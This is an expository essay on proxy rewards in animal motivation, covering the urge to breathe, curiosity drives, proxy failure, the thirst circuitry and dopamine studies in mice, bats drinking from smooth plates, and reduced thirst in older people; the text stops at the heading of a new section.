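# Proxy rewards in biological motivation: thirst, curiosity and how each can come apart from fitness

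## Why animals are rewarded for proxies of fitness

Biologists judge an organism's success by its fitness, its expected contribution of descendants to later generations. Animals cannot feel their fitness change, so they learn from things they can feel, such as water in the mouth, pain, a full stomach or solving a puzzle. These became rewarding or punishing because, over many generations, the animals that responded to them left more descendants. A proxy reward is a reward for something a nervous system can measure that usually accompanies something it cannot. Proxy rewards work well enough to keep most animals alive, but they can fail, sometimes fatally. Physiologists, psychologists and economists have studied them, as have researchers who write reward functions (rules that assign a reward to each situation or history) for artificial agents.

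### The urge to breathe

People who hold their breath soon feel an urge to inhale, which grows until they give in. They need oxygen, but the urge depends more on carbon dioxide than on oxygen. Baker, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe the mechanism in *The physiology of survival*. Receptors in the brainstem and in the arteries of the neck and chest respond to acidity, which rises with the carbon dioxide in the blood. The arterial receptors also respond to low oxygen, and idle breathing muscles add to the urge. Because the body produces carbon dioxide as it consumes oxygen, a person who breathes when the urge comes normally gets oxygen in time.

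A swimmer can break this link by breathing fast and deep before going under. This hyperventilation removes carbon dioxide from the blood and lungs but adds little oxygen. Under water, the muscles keep using oxygen, but carbon dioxide rises from such a low level that the swimmer may faint before the urge to breathe returns. Baker and his co-authors cite an estimate that 15 of 60 snorkelling deaths in Australia involved blackouts of this general kind.

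Pernett, Bergenhed and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of hyperventilation on oxygenation, apnea breaking points, diving response*, measured the effect in 18 volunteers with little or no experience of freediving. Each held their breath five times after normal breathing and five times after 15 seconds of hyperventilation, with their face in cold water. Hyperventilation lengthened the average breath-hold from 111 to 133 seconds. In the 13 volunteers with gas readings, exhaled carbon dioxide before the breath-hold was 17.4 mmHg with hyperventilation and 29.0 without. When they gave up, carbon dioxide was nearly the same in both conditions (38.5 mmHg with hyperventilation and 40.3 without), but oxygen was lower with hyperventilation (83.4 mmHg against 89.4). At equal times into the breath-hold, the oxygen saturation of the blood did not differ between the two conditions. Hyperventilation therefore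 delayed the warning from rising carbon dioxide without making the volunteers use oxygen any faster.

A *target* is the outcome that a reward signal was selected or designed to promote, in this case enough oxygen for the brain. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that earns reward in place of the target because the two usually go together, in this case a low level of carbon dioxide. The *reward signal* is the internal signal that strengthens the behaviour preceding it. It is distinct from the object or event that triggers it, so the relief is the signal and the lungful of air is the event. The example fits these terms a little loosely, because breathing is mostly a reflex and nobody has to learn it by trial and error. But surfacing is voluntary, and a diver who waits for discomfort before surfacing depends on the proxy.

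### Why fitness cannot serve as the reward

Low carbon dioxide is a proxy for oxygen, which is itself a proxy for fitness. Brains reward proxies rather than fitness because a reward teaches only if it follows an action soon enough, and often enough, for the brain to connect them. Offspring arrive long after the meal or escape that made them possible, and grandchildren may arrive after the animal's death. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* bases its argument on the claim that fitness plays out over longer than a lifetime, so organisms have to rely on more immediate systems that allow feedback and learning. Offspring are also rare. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter between humans leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time. And each birth has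 so many causes that an animal could learn very little from it about any one of them.

Suppose that one diet yields an average of two surviving offspring and another yields 2.1, and that the numbers vary as independent chance events do (a Poisson distribution). To detect the difference with 80 per cent reliability at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an observer would need records of about 3,000 lives on each diet. An animal has only one life, so it cannot make this comparison itself. Selection in effect does so, because it acts on whole populations over many generations, and animals that happen to enjoy the better diet become more common. A single animal that has inherited this enjoyment can then learn from it within seconds.

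Economists have made a similar argument. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) asked what biological purpose might be served by a utility function, a scale of how much an individual values each outcome. In his model, individuals must learn from experience things like which foods are most useful where they live. Samuelson and Swinkels explain that individuals who valued only descendants would have too small a sample to learn this from, and that a built-in liking for certain nutrients eases the problem.

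Built-in rewards also make further learning possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the example of a thorny bush. Pain is an innate, primitive proxy for harm, and an animal that can imagine stepping into the bush can avoid it without feeling the thorns again. The avoidance is a *learned value*, a prediction of future reward (or, here, punishment) that an individual acquires during its lifetime.

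### When it pays to reward the act

Samuelson and Swinkels built a model in which the question has an exact answer. An agent can take or leave an opportunity, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it takes the opportunity and q if it doesn't. The agent can't observe p or q, but it receives a noisy signal about each and uses the same rule to convert both signals into estimates. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, while eating has its own utility, y. The agent eats whenever y + δ is above zero, where δ is its estimate of p − q. Its fitness would be highest if it ate whenever the true p − q was above zero.

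The question is which y selection would favour. If y = 0, the agent eats only because it understands that eating helps it survive. Samuelson and Swinkels proved that the best y satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

When the agent is undecided, eating and not eating should actually be equally good on average. So giving no reward for eating (y = 0) is best only if an agent that judges the two equal is right on average. If its judgment is systematically wrong when it is undecided, it helps to reward or penalise eating. An agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would need no liking for food, and would do strictly better without one.

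In one of their examples, p varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The value of q is always one third, but the agent's signal about q is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the agent takes at face value. On average, the agent therefore overestimates how safe it is to go without food. The best value of y is one third. Working through the example shows that an agent with no taste for eating succeeds 50 per cent of the time, an agent with the best taste succeeds about 52.5 per cent of the time, and an agent with perfect knowledge of q would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time. The reward recovers less than half of the success lost through ignorance of q, and the agent still makes mistakes in the environment to which its tastes are fitted.

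The strength of a reward reflects the error an animal would otherwise make about an act, in cases where the choice is close enough for the reward to change it. It does not reflect how much the act matters for fitness. For example, Samuelson and Swinkels point out that courtship needs no reward of its own if the agent likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it.

They argue that selection adjusts tastes rather than improving beliefs because a taste is much easier to adjust. If some animals like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour the more successful ones, however complicated the chemistry of vitamin A is. A brain with inborn knowledge of that chemistry would take vastly more trial and error to produce. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, similarly separates what evolution settles from what the individual learns.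 A long evolutionary history has established that food is good, but only the individual can find out where the food is.

The model is stylised, and Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that its single rule for reading every signal is an extreme assumption. It also gives the agent a utility for reproductive success from the start, whereas most animals presumably have no idea of reproductive success. This strengthens the conclusion, since only nearer rewards can motivate such animals.

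### Drives without a bodily need

This leaves open which nearer things an animal should find rewarding. The psychologist Clark Hull gave an influential answer in 1943. He held that animals act to reduce physiological imbalances. In his theory, a shortage of food or water produces a drive, and any behaviour that reduces the drive grows stronger. This ties reward to *homeostasis*, the process of keeping a bodily variable, such as the concentration of the blood, near a set point. The theory readily explains why a thirsty rat learns the way to water.

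Around 1950, Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers that opened only in the right order. The monkeys could see that there was no food inside, but they worked at it eagerly until they could solve it with high accuracy. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) reports that their learning curve looked to Harlow just like that of an animal working from hunger or thirst. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) describes similar results from later experiments, in which Butler trained monkeys to perform actions for a view of other monkeys through a window, and Kish trained mice with no reward except a click or a movement of the cage platform.

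Daniel Berlyne, whose 1966 paper Nagel discusses, made two observations that count against the possible defense of Hull that exploration had become rewarding to these animals by association, because it had led them to food in the past. First, young animals play and explore too early in life for such an association to have formed. Second, animals sometimes investigate something new or complex even when doing so is dangerous, or when they are hungry or thirsty and could attend to those needs instead. In a 1925 experiment, rats deprived of food for 24 hours explored the fresh bedding in their cage before eating the food in plain view, which association with food can hardly explain.

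Another response was to add new drives to the list, and Harlow himself wrote of a "manipulation drive". But opening a latch doesn't reduce any bodily shortage, so this use of "drive" drops Hull's explanation that actions are rewarding because they reduce such shortages.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic drives

In *What are intrinsic motivations?*, Baldassarre (2011) proposed an explanation for why selection would make solving a puzzle rewarding even if it relieves no bodily need. The explanation distinguishes two kinds of drive. *Extrinsic drives* such as hunger and thirst produce learning signals from events in the body's regulation, and guide an animal towards behaviour that raises its fitness directly. *Intrinsic drives* such as curiosity produce learning signals from events within the brain. They lead the animal to acquire knowledge and skills, which contribute to fitness only later, when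 the animal uses them.

The distinction implies an observable difference in timing. According to Baldassarre (2019) in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, hunger goes away after a meal and returns when the body runs short, whereas curiosity about a particular fact tends to go away for good once the animal has learned it, unless it forgets. The benefits of intrinsic drives are also hard to measure because they are delayed. *Intrinsically motivated action–outcome learning and goal-based action recall* (Baldassarre, Mannella and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment designed around this delay. Children played with a board of buttons and received no reward. For one group, each button also opened a small box. Later the experimenters put a sticker in one of the boxes. In pilot results, the children whose buttons had opened boxes during play tended to get the sticker out faster.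 The finding is preliminary and the experiment did not measure fitness, but the result fits the theory because something the children learned without reward became useful when a reward appeared.

The line between extrinsic and intrinsic drives is less sharp than the 2011 definition suggests. A sexual drive does not restore a bodily variable to a set point, and Baldassarre's later paper allows extrinsic drives to respond to resources outside the body, such as a mate or the smell of prey. It also states that some intrinsic drives do not depend on a measure of the animal's knowledge. Drinking is rewarding even apart from the rehydration that follows. Some researchers hold that the two kinds of drive form a continuum. The distinction is still useful because it directs attention to whether the proxy is measured in the state of the body or in what the brain knows and predicts.

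The second group contains several quantities that everyday language does not clearly distinguish. *Novelty* means that a stimulus, or a combination of stimuli, is not in an agent's memory. *Surprise* measures how improbable an observation was under the agent's predictions, and equals minus the logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2, each toss of a fair coin carries one bit of surprise, however many tosses came before. *Information gain* measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, commonly as the divergence of its new probabilities from its old ones. Someone who already knows that the coin is fair gains no information about it from another toss. *Learning progress* is the rate at which the agent's predictions improve, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was among the first to write algorithms that reward it.

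The differences matter because each quantity would make a different proxy. Nagel retells Schmidhuber's example of an agent watching random static on a television screen. Every frame is very improbable, so a reward for surprise in the logarithmic sense would keep the agent watching forever, whereas a reward for learning progress would not, because static contains no pattern to learn. Nagel calls the static unsurprising because a viewer has no particular expectations about it, which shows how far the everyday sense of "surprise" can differ from the mathematical one.

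### How proxies and targets come apart

A hyperventilating swimmer illustrates a *missed need*, in which the target is in danger but the signal is absent. In a *false reward*, the signal occurs although nothing has served the target. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives the example of an animal eating a sweet fruit that turns out to be poisonous. *Excess* is the pursuit of a proxy beyond the point where it serves the target, such as continuing to eat when the body already has more energy than it can use. In *direct triggering*, something acts on the reward machinery to produce the signal without the events it normally indicates, as some drugs do. These failures can overlap. A drug that triggers the signal directly also produces a false reward, and a person who keeps taking it may go on to excess.

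The most common cause of divergence is a change in conditions. Selection can fit a proxy only to the conditions an animal's ancestors lived in, and the correlation between proxy and target may not hold elsewhere. For example, few of our ancestors probably hyperventilated before swimming under water, so selection had little chance to fit the urge to breathe to that situation. Proxies can also diverge from their targets without a change in conditions, as the mistakes of the well-adapted eater in Samuelson and Swinkels's example show.

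John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give a general account of such cases, which they call proxy failure, in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. Their opening example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials fighting the plague paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats appeared in the streets and some people began to breed rats. In their account, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. The regulator may be a colonial government, peahens choosing mates, or the brain circuits that set priorities among actions. In the brain, the "agents" are neural representations of actions and stimuli that compete for influence, so a proxy can fail without anyone intending to cheat.

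John and colleagues argue that regulators can seldom do without proxies, because many goals can't be observed directly, nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, and choosing consistently among options requires a common scale for ranking them. Pressure towards failure arises when feedback makes whatever raises the proxy more frequent and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do nothing for the goal. Feedback will sooner or later lead the system to those ways, which are often easier. Breeding rats for their tails, for example, was presumably easier than catching them in sewers. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet rigorously tested the claim that failure becomes more likely as the system becomes more complex.

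"Failure" here means that the proxy diverges from the goal, often only partially. Pressure toward divergence need not cause collapse, because other forces can limit it. Some proxies remain informative even as they inflate, and others are so closely tied to the goal causally that the two can diverge very little. Most importantly, selection may also act on the regulator. A firm that rewards its staff for useless work may go bankrupt, and an animal whose rewards badly mislead it leaves fewer descendants.

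Some evolutionary biologists turn this last point into an objection, which John and colleagues describe in their discussion of animal signals. On this adaptationist view, natural selection will by now have eliminated signals that mislead the animals relying on them, so a signal that persists is probably reliable, and proxy failure is of negligible importance. John and colleagues answer that this conclusion often depends on which parts of a system one assumes have reached equilibrium. A system that is still changing may contain failures that selection has not yet corrected.

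Most mammals cannot perceive their own oxygen level and instead sense carbon dioxide "as a proxy for low oxygen", according to McKnight, Bønnelycke and colleagues (2025) in *Cognitive perception of circulating oxygen in seals*. This proxy is dangerous for an animal that feeds under water, so McKnight and colleagues reasoned that selection should strongly favour any ability to perceive oxygen itself. They gave grey seals altered gas mixtures to breathe between dives. The seals stayed down longer when their blood held more oxygen, and carbon dioxide levels made no difference. An adaptationist would expect this of a species that has long depended on diving. Humans, whose ancestors seldom faced the danger, still rely largely on carbon dioxide.

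## Thirst and the water balance of the body

Land animals constantly lose water and have to replace it by drinking and eating. The brain can't directly measure how much water the whole body contains, so it relies on a chain of proxies. It uses the concentration of the blood as a proxy for the water in the body's cells, water in the gut as a proxy for what the blood's concentration will soon be, and liquid in the mouth as a proxy for water in the gut. Each proxy is available sooner than the thing it stands for, but can more easily mislead the brain. Physiologists have recorded from the neurons involved at every step in mice, so they can see where the proxies fail and what corrects the errors.

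### What thirst neurons measure

When an animal runs short of water, the salts and other dissolved particles in its blood become more concentrated, which draws water out of its cells. The subfornical organ, a small structure in the forebrain, lacks the barrier that separates most of the brain from the blood, so its neurons can respond to the blood directly. In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) recorded a group of these neurons in awake mice. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active and measured the light through an optical fibre.

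An injection of concentrated salt quickly raised the neurons' activity, and larger doses raised it more. Mannitol, which contains no sodium, had a similar effect when it added the same number of particles, so the neurons respond to total concentration rather than to sodium. Their activity also rose, though more slowly, when the experimenters reduced blood volume or blood pressure. Drugs that block the hormone angiotensin abolished these slower responses but not the response to salt. The neurons therefore receive at least two kinds of information about the blood, by different routes.

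These neurons also drive drinking. When experimenters switch them on with light, mice that need no water drink voraciously. When Zimmerman and colleagues used light to silence them, mice that had gone without water overnight did not drink until about two minutes after the silencing ended. Silencing the same neurons did not reduce how much hungry mice ate.

People feel thirsty only when their blood rises above a certain concentration. *Inputs to Thirst and Drinking during Water Restriction and Rehydration* suggests that this threshold is useful because, without it, minor deviations would constantly draw attention and disrupt other important behaviour. Some of the gap between the proxy and the target is therefore probably beneficial, because tracking the target more closely would do more harm than good.

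### Why drinking stops so soon

Thirst doesn't depend on the blood alone. Swallowed water takes tens of minutes to pass into the blood, so if nothing else eased thirst, an animal would go on drinking long after it had swallowed enough. The volunteers in *Thirst following water deprivation in humans* drank 65 per cent of their total intake in the first two and a half minutes. Their thirst eased, and their drinking slowed sharply, before their blood had become significantly more dilute.

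Zimmerman and colleagues found the same mismatch in the thirst neurons of mice. After a night without water, a change in the blood had made these neurons highly active. Their activity began to fall at the first lick, was well down within a minute, and held steady whenever the mice paused. The mice stopped drinking when the activity reached its normal level. Yet blood samples taken five minutes after the water became available showed no change in concentration or volume, so something other than the blood had ended the thirst.

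The neurons' activity fell only when liquid entered the mouth. The sight of water had no effect, and neither did cues that the mice had learned to associate with water or several hundred licks at an empty bottle. Mice that drank salt water too concentrated to rehydrate them showed the same initial fall in activity as mice that drank fresh water, but in the mice that drank salt water the fall reversed after about a minute.

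Each lick of cold water reduced the activity of the thirst neurons more than a lick of warm water did. Whatever the water's temperature, the mice drank until the activity returned to normal, which implies that they needed less cold water to be satisfied. When the experimenters put a piece of cold, dry metal in the mouths of thirsty mice, the activity also fell quickly, but metal at room temperature did not have this effect. This may explain why thirsty rodents lick cold metal, and why people find that sucking ice chips relieves thirst more than the small amount of water in them would suggest.

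The same neurons anticipate a shortage as well as a recovery. Food eventually makes the blood more concentrated, and many animals drink mostly at meals. When hungry mice ate with no water available, the activity of their thirst neurons rose from the start of the meal and levelled off within 15 minutes, before their blood became more concentrated. Silencing the neurons greatly reduced how much the mice drank with their food. Events in the mouth can therefore raise or lower thirst without a change in the blood's concentration.

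Augustine's dissertation, *Neural architecture underlying thirst regulation* (2019), traced part of the pathway that reduces thirst. Some inhibitory neurons in the median preoptic nucleus, which is next to the subfornical organ in the thirst circuit, become active when a mouse gulps liquid and stop when it stops. They respond to liquids but not to solid food, and directly inhibit the thirst neurons. When Augustine and his colleagues disabled them, mice drank too much. According to Scientific American's *Does Thirst Start in the Mouth or the Gut?*, water, saline and oil activated this pathway to a similar degree. The pathway responds to gulping, which is a good proxy for hydration only if the liquid is mostly water.

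### A correction from the gut

If gulping alone quenched thirst, an animal could fill its stomach with seawater and die of dehydration. The reversal that followed a drink of salt water suggested that a slower signal was correcting the quick one from gulping. In *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*, Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019) looked for this slower signal by delivering fluid through tubes straight into the stomachs of mice, bypassing the mouth.

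Water delivered in this way reduced the activity of the thirst neurons after an average of 105 seconds, and concentrated salt water increased it. Across a range of salt concentrations, the change in activity was very nearly proportional to the concentration of the fluid, and it was complete before the experimenters could detect any change in the blood. Even particles that the gut cannot absorb changed the neurons' activity. The body must therefore measure concentration in or near the gut, probably in the upper small intestine. Cutting the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain, greatly weakened the response. Caltech's *How Gut Neurons Communicate with the Brain to Control Thirst* describes later work which found that vagus neurons respond strongly to changes of concentration in the gut, whereas the spinal neurons that serve the gut do not.

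The gut signal can quench thirst without any signal from the mouth. Dehydrated mice that received water in the stomach did not drink when then offered water. When the experimenters used light to keep the thirst neurons active, the mice drank as though they had received no water.

Another experiment separated the two signals more cleanly. Zimmerman and colleagues put a small dose of salt into the stomachs of dehydrated mice, then let them drink pure water. Each bout of drinking reduced the activity of the thirst neurons, as usual, but the activity rebounded as soon as the bout ended, as it does when a mouse drinks salt water. The same dose of salt injected into the body cavity caused no such rebound. The contents of the gut therefore determined whether the quick effect of drinking lasted. Yuki Oka, who led Augustine's laboratory at Caltech, described the gut signal to Scientific American as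 a "checking mechanism".

The gut signal mainly affects when an animal stops drinking. Salt in the stomach did not make well-hydrated mice start drinking, though it made dehydrated mice drink more. Augustine found that a separate group of inhibitory neurons in the subfornical organ carries at least part of this signal. These neurons responded to water, whether a mouse drank it or received it in the stomach, but not to silicone oil or to saline as concentrated as the blood. When he silenced them, mice drank more water but no more saline.

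This arrangement limits the harm done when the quick signal from the mouth is wrong. A mouse that drinks the wrong liquid is thirsty again within a minute or two. Without that signal, nothing would restrain the mouse's drinking for nearly two minutes, and a very thirsty mouse can swallow a lot in that time.

### What makes drinking rewarding

An animal stops drinking when its thirst is quenched, but this does not explain how it learns to look for water. If Hull was right that animals learn whatever behaviour reduces a bodily need, relief from thirst should be the reward. Augustine tested this by measuring dopamine, a chemical messenger that strengthens behaviour when neurons release it at the right moment. He gave seven mice a protein that fluoresces when it binds dopamine and recorded from the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region closely involved in reward.

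Dopamine rose quickly when thirsty mice drank water, and it rose just as much when they drank saline, which would not have diluted their blood. But when Augustine infused enough water into the stomach to calm the thirst neurons and stop mice drinking, dopamine did not rise. In six mice, he also directly activated the inhibitory neurons that quench thirst. The mice drank much less, so the manipulation worked, but it released no dopamine.

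He then tested whether mice would work for the relief. Six thirsty mice learned to press a lever for water, then went through sessions in which pressing brought only an empty bottle. When they could earn water again, every third press delivered 20 microlitres, into the stomach in some sessions and into the mouth in later ones. The mice resumed pressing only when the water went into the mouth. Augustine told Scientific American that water in the gut "is not rewarding even though it is satiating".

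The lever test does not fully support this conclusion. Water in the stomach takes well over a minute to affect the thirst neurons, and each dose was a fiftieth of the millilitre that Augustine had used to quench thirst. A mouse might not connect such a small, delayed effect with pressing the lever, even if the effect was worth having. The stomach sessions also always came before the mouth sessions. The dopamine measurements avoid these problems because the mice did not have to learn anything, but they cover only some of the ways relief could matter. According to the review *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, the unpleasantness of thirst is part of what drives an animal to drink. Augustine's results show that relief is not enough to release dopamine where he measured it, but animals may still be motivated by relief.

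The state of the body sets how rewarding water in the mouth will be, even though the mouth triggers the reward. In *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning*, a sip of water released a burst of dopamine in thirsty mice and much less in mice that had drunk their fill. This dependence on the body is why thirst still belongs among the extrinsic drives.

### A second signal, ten minutes later

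If the mouth supplied the only reward, a thirsty mouse would learn to value salt water as highly as fresh water. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found a later signal that could prevent this. They used a miniature microscope to watch individual dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain that supplies dopamine to the nucleus accumbens and several other regions. Thirsty mice had five minutes to drink. As expected, 22 per cent of the neurons became active while the mice were licking. But 39 per cent became active about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone.

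This second wave followed the rehydration of the body. It did not appear in mice that drank salt water, although their dopamine neurons had responded during the drinking. When Grove and colleagues put water directly into the stomach, it appeared and lasted about half an hour. Water injected into the abdomen increased the neurons' activity and concentrated salt decreased it, at the same pace as the blood changed. The neurons responded much less when the experimenters lowered blood volume or pressure. So this late signal also tracks a proxy, the concentration of the blood, rather than the amount of water in the body.

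The thirst neurons of the subfornical organ influence the second wave of dopamine activity but do not cause it. Activating these neurons in mice that needed no water had little effect on the dopamine neurons by itself, but it made the dopamine neurons respond more strongly when water then reached the stomach. The signal that the blood has become more dilute seems to reach the dopamine neurons through the lateral hypothalamus, since silencing inhibitory neurons there blocked the dopamine response to water.

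Grove and colleagues tested whether the second wave teaches the animal anything by separating the taste of a drink from its effect on the body. Each lick of a flavoured solution triggered an infusion of the same volume of another fluid into the mouse's stomach. The infusion was water for one flavour, which hydrated the mouse, and saline for the other, which mildly dehydrated it. At first, the mice could not tell from the taste which drink would hydrate them. They had three one-hour training sessions with each solution on its own, and before and after this training they could choose between the two flavours without infusions. After training, they strongly preferred the flavour that had been paired with water. The amount of dopamine released as they drank each solution had also changed.

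In these sessions the mice were still drinking while their earlier sips were being absorbed, so signals from the mouth and the blood overlapped. Grove and colleagues therefore cut the drinking time to ten minutes, which is roughly when the second wave begins. Mice still learned the preference, but when the researchers used light to silence the dopamine neurons from minute 10 to minute 60, after the drink was gone, the mice did not learn it. Control mice that received the same light but lacked the light-sensitive protein learned normally.

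The dopamine neurons' activity after drinking had ended was therefore necessary for learning about the drink. However, silencing the neurons for 50 minutes removes all their activity, not just their response to water, so it might have disrupted memory formation more generally. Because the second wave depends on rehydration, the simpler interpretation, that learning required the response to water, is more likely. It remains unclear how the brain connects a flavour with a change in the blood ten minutes later, a delay far longer than the few seconds covered by most accounts of reward learning.

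### How far the two studies agree

Where each team measured dopamine explains most of the apparent conflict between Augustine's study, which seems to show that drinking is rewarding but rehydration isn't, and the study by Grove and colleagues, which seems to show that rehydration is essential. Grove and colleagues recorded dopamine release at seven sites. Drinking released dopamine at many of them, including the nucleus accumbens. Water in the gut released it at several sites but not in the accumbens, which matches Augustine's finding. After the water had reached the blood, the main release was in the ventral tegmental area, where Augustine had no dopamine sensor.

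Grove and colleagues found dopamine release in the dorsal striatum, another forebrain region, when water went into the stomach, but Augustine did not. Timing may explain this remaining discrepancy. Augustine's infusions lasted two minutes, and he compared dopamine levels over about the first minute. The infusions in the later study lasted 12 minutes, and the recordings continued until minute 50.

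The behavioural results are also compatible. Grove and colleagues note that earlier attempts to make animals work for water in the stomach had failed, as Augustine's did. They chose flavours because a flavour and its effect on the body normally occur together, whereas a lever and a stomach infusion never do. On this reading, liquid in the mouth gives an immediate reward, and rehydration later adjusts how rewarding that liquid will be next time. An animal needs both, because it attaches the value to what it senses in the mouth and relies on changes in the blood to keep that value accurate.

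Augustine concluded that learning about water requires the signals that accompany drinking but not the reduction of thirst. That conclusion can still be true, because relief and rehydration happen at different times. The activity of the thirst neurons falls within a minute or two, and the second wave of dopamine comes about eight minutes later, when the blood changes. Neither study found that the fall in thirst-neuron activity produces learning. Hull's theory therefore fails if "need" means the feeling of thirst, but does better if it means the body's shortage of water.

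### Sham drinking

The flavour experiments show that mice learn how much a drink is worth, but not whether the quick quenching of thirst is also learned. It could be an inherited reflex that evolved when most drinkable liquids were water. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* treats taste as an estimate of how a drink will later affect the body, which is compatible with either origin.

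Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, tested this with sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but the water never rehydrates it. Physiologists have long known that animals feel satisfied for a while even if the water drains out of the oesophagus straight after they swallow it. Liu and colleagues found that sham drinking rapidly reduced the activity of the thirst neurons in proportion to the water drunk, and that the reduction lasted for tens of minutes after the drinking stopped. It occurred only when water passed through the mouth, not with licking or swallowing alone.

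With repeated sham drinking, the effect faded. An inherited reflex to water in the mouth should have kept working, because the water was the same each time and only the animal's experience of what followed had changed. Experiments with concentrated salt water showed that experience can also strengthen the effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the feeling of quenched thirst is a learned prediction of the future state of the body. *The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Francisco, reports the same pattern in the median preoptic nucleus of rats. It probably doesn't count as independent confirmation, because Zachary Knight, the senior author of the paper by Liu and colleagues, runs his laboratory at the same university.

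In the mouse experiments, signals from the mouth seemed to suppress thirst only briefly unless a signal from the gut confirmed that water had arrived. Augustine saw the thirst neurons recover quickly after mice drank saline as concentrated as blood, which gives the gut neither extra water nor extra salt to detect. But sham drinking suppresses thirst for tens of minutes, even though no confirming signal comes from the gut. Perhaps the gut's main role is to correct a wrong prediction from the mouth, so that the prediction stands when the gut sends no signal. Or saline may taste different enough from water to produce a weaker prediction. The difference could also lie in the species or in the neurons recorded. Comparing sham drinking of water and of saline in the same animals would help to decide between these explanations.

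Whichever explanation is right, the mouth signal is much less rigid than the metal experiment suggests. Cold metal may calm a mouse's thirst neurons because sudden coolness in its mouth has nearly always meant water. If the mouse only ever licked cool metal and no other cool thing, the effect would probably wear off. A swimmer who hyperventilates has no such protection, because the first time the urge to breathe comes too late may kill them. Thirst is easier to correct because a single bad drink is rarely fatal and the body detects the result within minutes.

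### Bats and smooth plates

An animal has to recognise water before it can drink, and the proxy it uses can be inherited. Bats that navigate by echolocation find water by its echo. A calm pond reflects their calls away like a mirror, and in nature no other large surface is as smooth. In 2010, Stefan Greif and Björn Siemers released bats in a room with smooth artificial plates. All 15 species they tested, from three families, tried to drink from the plates, according to the Max Planck Society's *Ears tuned to water*. The bats did this with metal, plastic and varnished wood, according to National Geographic's *How bats find water and why metal confuses them*, but ignored plates with small ridges.

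The bats gave little weight to other evidence that the plates were not water. When the experimenters turned off the lights, which removed the conflicting visual evidence, the number of drinking attempts in ten minutes rose from 100 to 160, according to CORDIS's *How echolocation makes bats mistake mirrors for water*. Young bats that Greif and Siemers had raised in captivity, and that had never encountered a pond or river, tried to drink the first time they came across a smooth surface, so they must have inherited the association between smoothness and water.

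In the laboratory, some bats tried to drink from a plate 100 times or more, but they had no real water to go to while the plate was there, so this doesn't show that nothing can correct the drive. Russo, Cistrone and Jones (2012), in *Sensory Ecology of Water Detection by Bats*, ran the test at cattle troughs in the Italian Apennines where hundreds of wild bats drink every night. They covered one trough, or half of a long one, with a sheet of transparent plastic and left water open beside it. In the first experiment, they filmed 299 bats making 1,484 attempts to drink from the plastic. On average, a bat tried 5.4 times on plastic, compared with 1.4 times on water. One bat tried the plastic 45 times, but most gave up after fewer than ten attempts and either left or flew to the open water and drank.

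The smooth echo is a false cue rather than a false reward. It leads the bat to expect water, but the bat's mouth touches dry plastic and the reward presumably never comes, which is why the mistake ends. The bat inherits the cue and can use it on its first flight, but failure at a particular trough can override it there within seconds. The general response to smooth surfaces seems to survive, however, since the bats in the field mistook the plastic for water even at a trough they knew. A bat in a landscape with many smooth artificial surfaces might have to learn separately that each one is not water.

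### Weak thirst in old age

A person can also be dehydrated without feeling thirsty. In *Reduced thirst after water deprivation in healthy elderly men* (1984), Paddy Phillips and his colleagues compared seven healthy men aged 67 to 75 with seven aged 20 to 31. All of them went without water for 24 hours, and the two groups lost similar amounts of weight. The older men's blood became more concentrated, yet they felt less thirsty. When water was available, they drank too little to return their blood to its earlier concentration.

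The older men's brains did detect the change. The men released more vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, and their vasopressin response to a given blood concentration was at least as strong as the younger men's. Thirst can therefore fail as a proxy even when the body measures dehydration accurately, if the measurement no longer produces enough motivation to drink.

Phillips, Bretherton and colleagues (1993), in *Effects of drinking on thirst and vasopressin in dehydrated elderly men*, repeated the comparison with ten men in each age group. This time the blood of both groups changed by similar amounts, and thirst still rose less in the older men. In a brain-imaging study, Gary Egan and his colleagues made 12 older and 10 younger men thirsty with injections of salt water and then let them drink freely. HealthDay's *Lack of Strong Thirst Signals Leads Elderly to Drink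 Too Little* reports that the older men drank less, and that thirst-related activity in their brains subsided after much less water. If so, age may both weaken the urge to start drinking and bring on the signal to stop earlier. All three studies were small and included only men.

Healthy older people usually drink enough with meals and out of habit, so their weaker thirst matters most in hot weather, illness or other conditions that increase water loss. Rolls and Phillips, in *Aging and Disturbances of Thirst and Fluid Balance*, add that ageing kidneys conserve water less well, which makes thirst more necessary even as it declines.

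Experience does little to correct weakened thirst in old age. A bat that tries to drink from plastic gets immediate evidence of its mistake, and a mouse that drinks salt water is thirsty again within minutes, but an older person who doesn't drink because he feels no thirst gets no comparable feedback. Selection has probably done little to correct the problem either, because it acts only weakly on defects that appear after most people have finished having children. An older person who knows that his body can need water without making him thirsty can still drink at set times on a hot day.

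## Sweetness and saltiness as signs of nutrients

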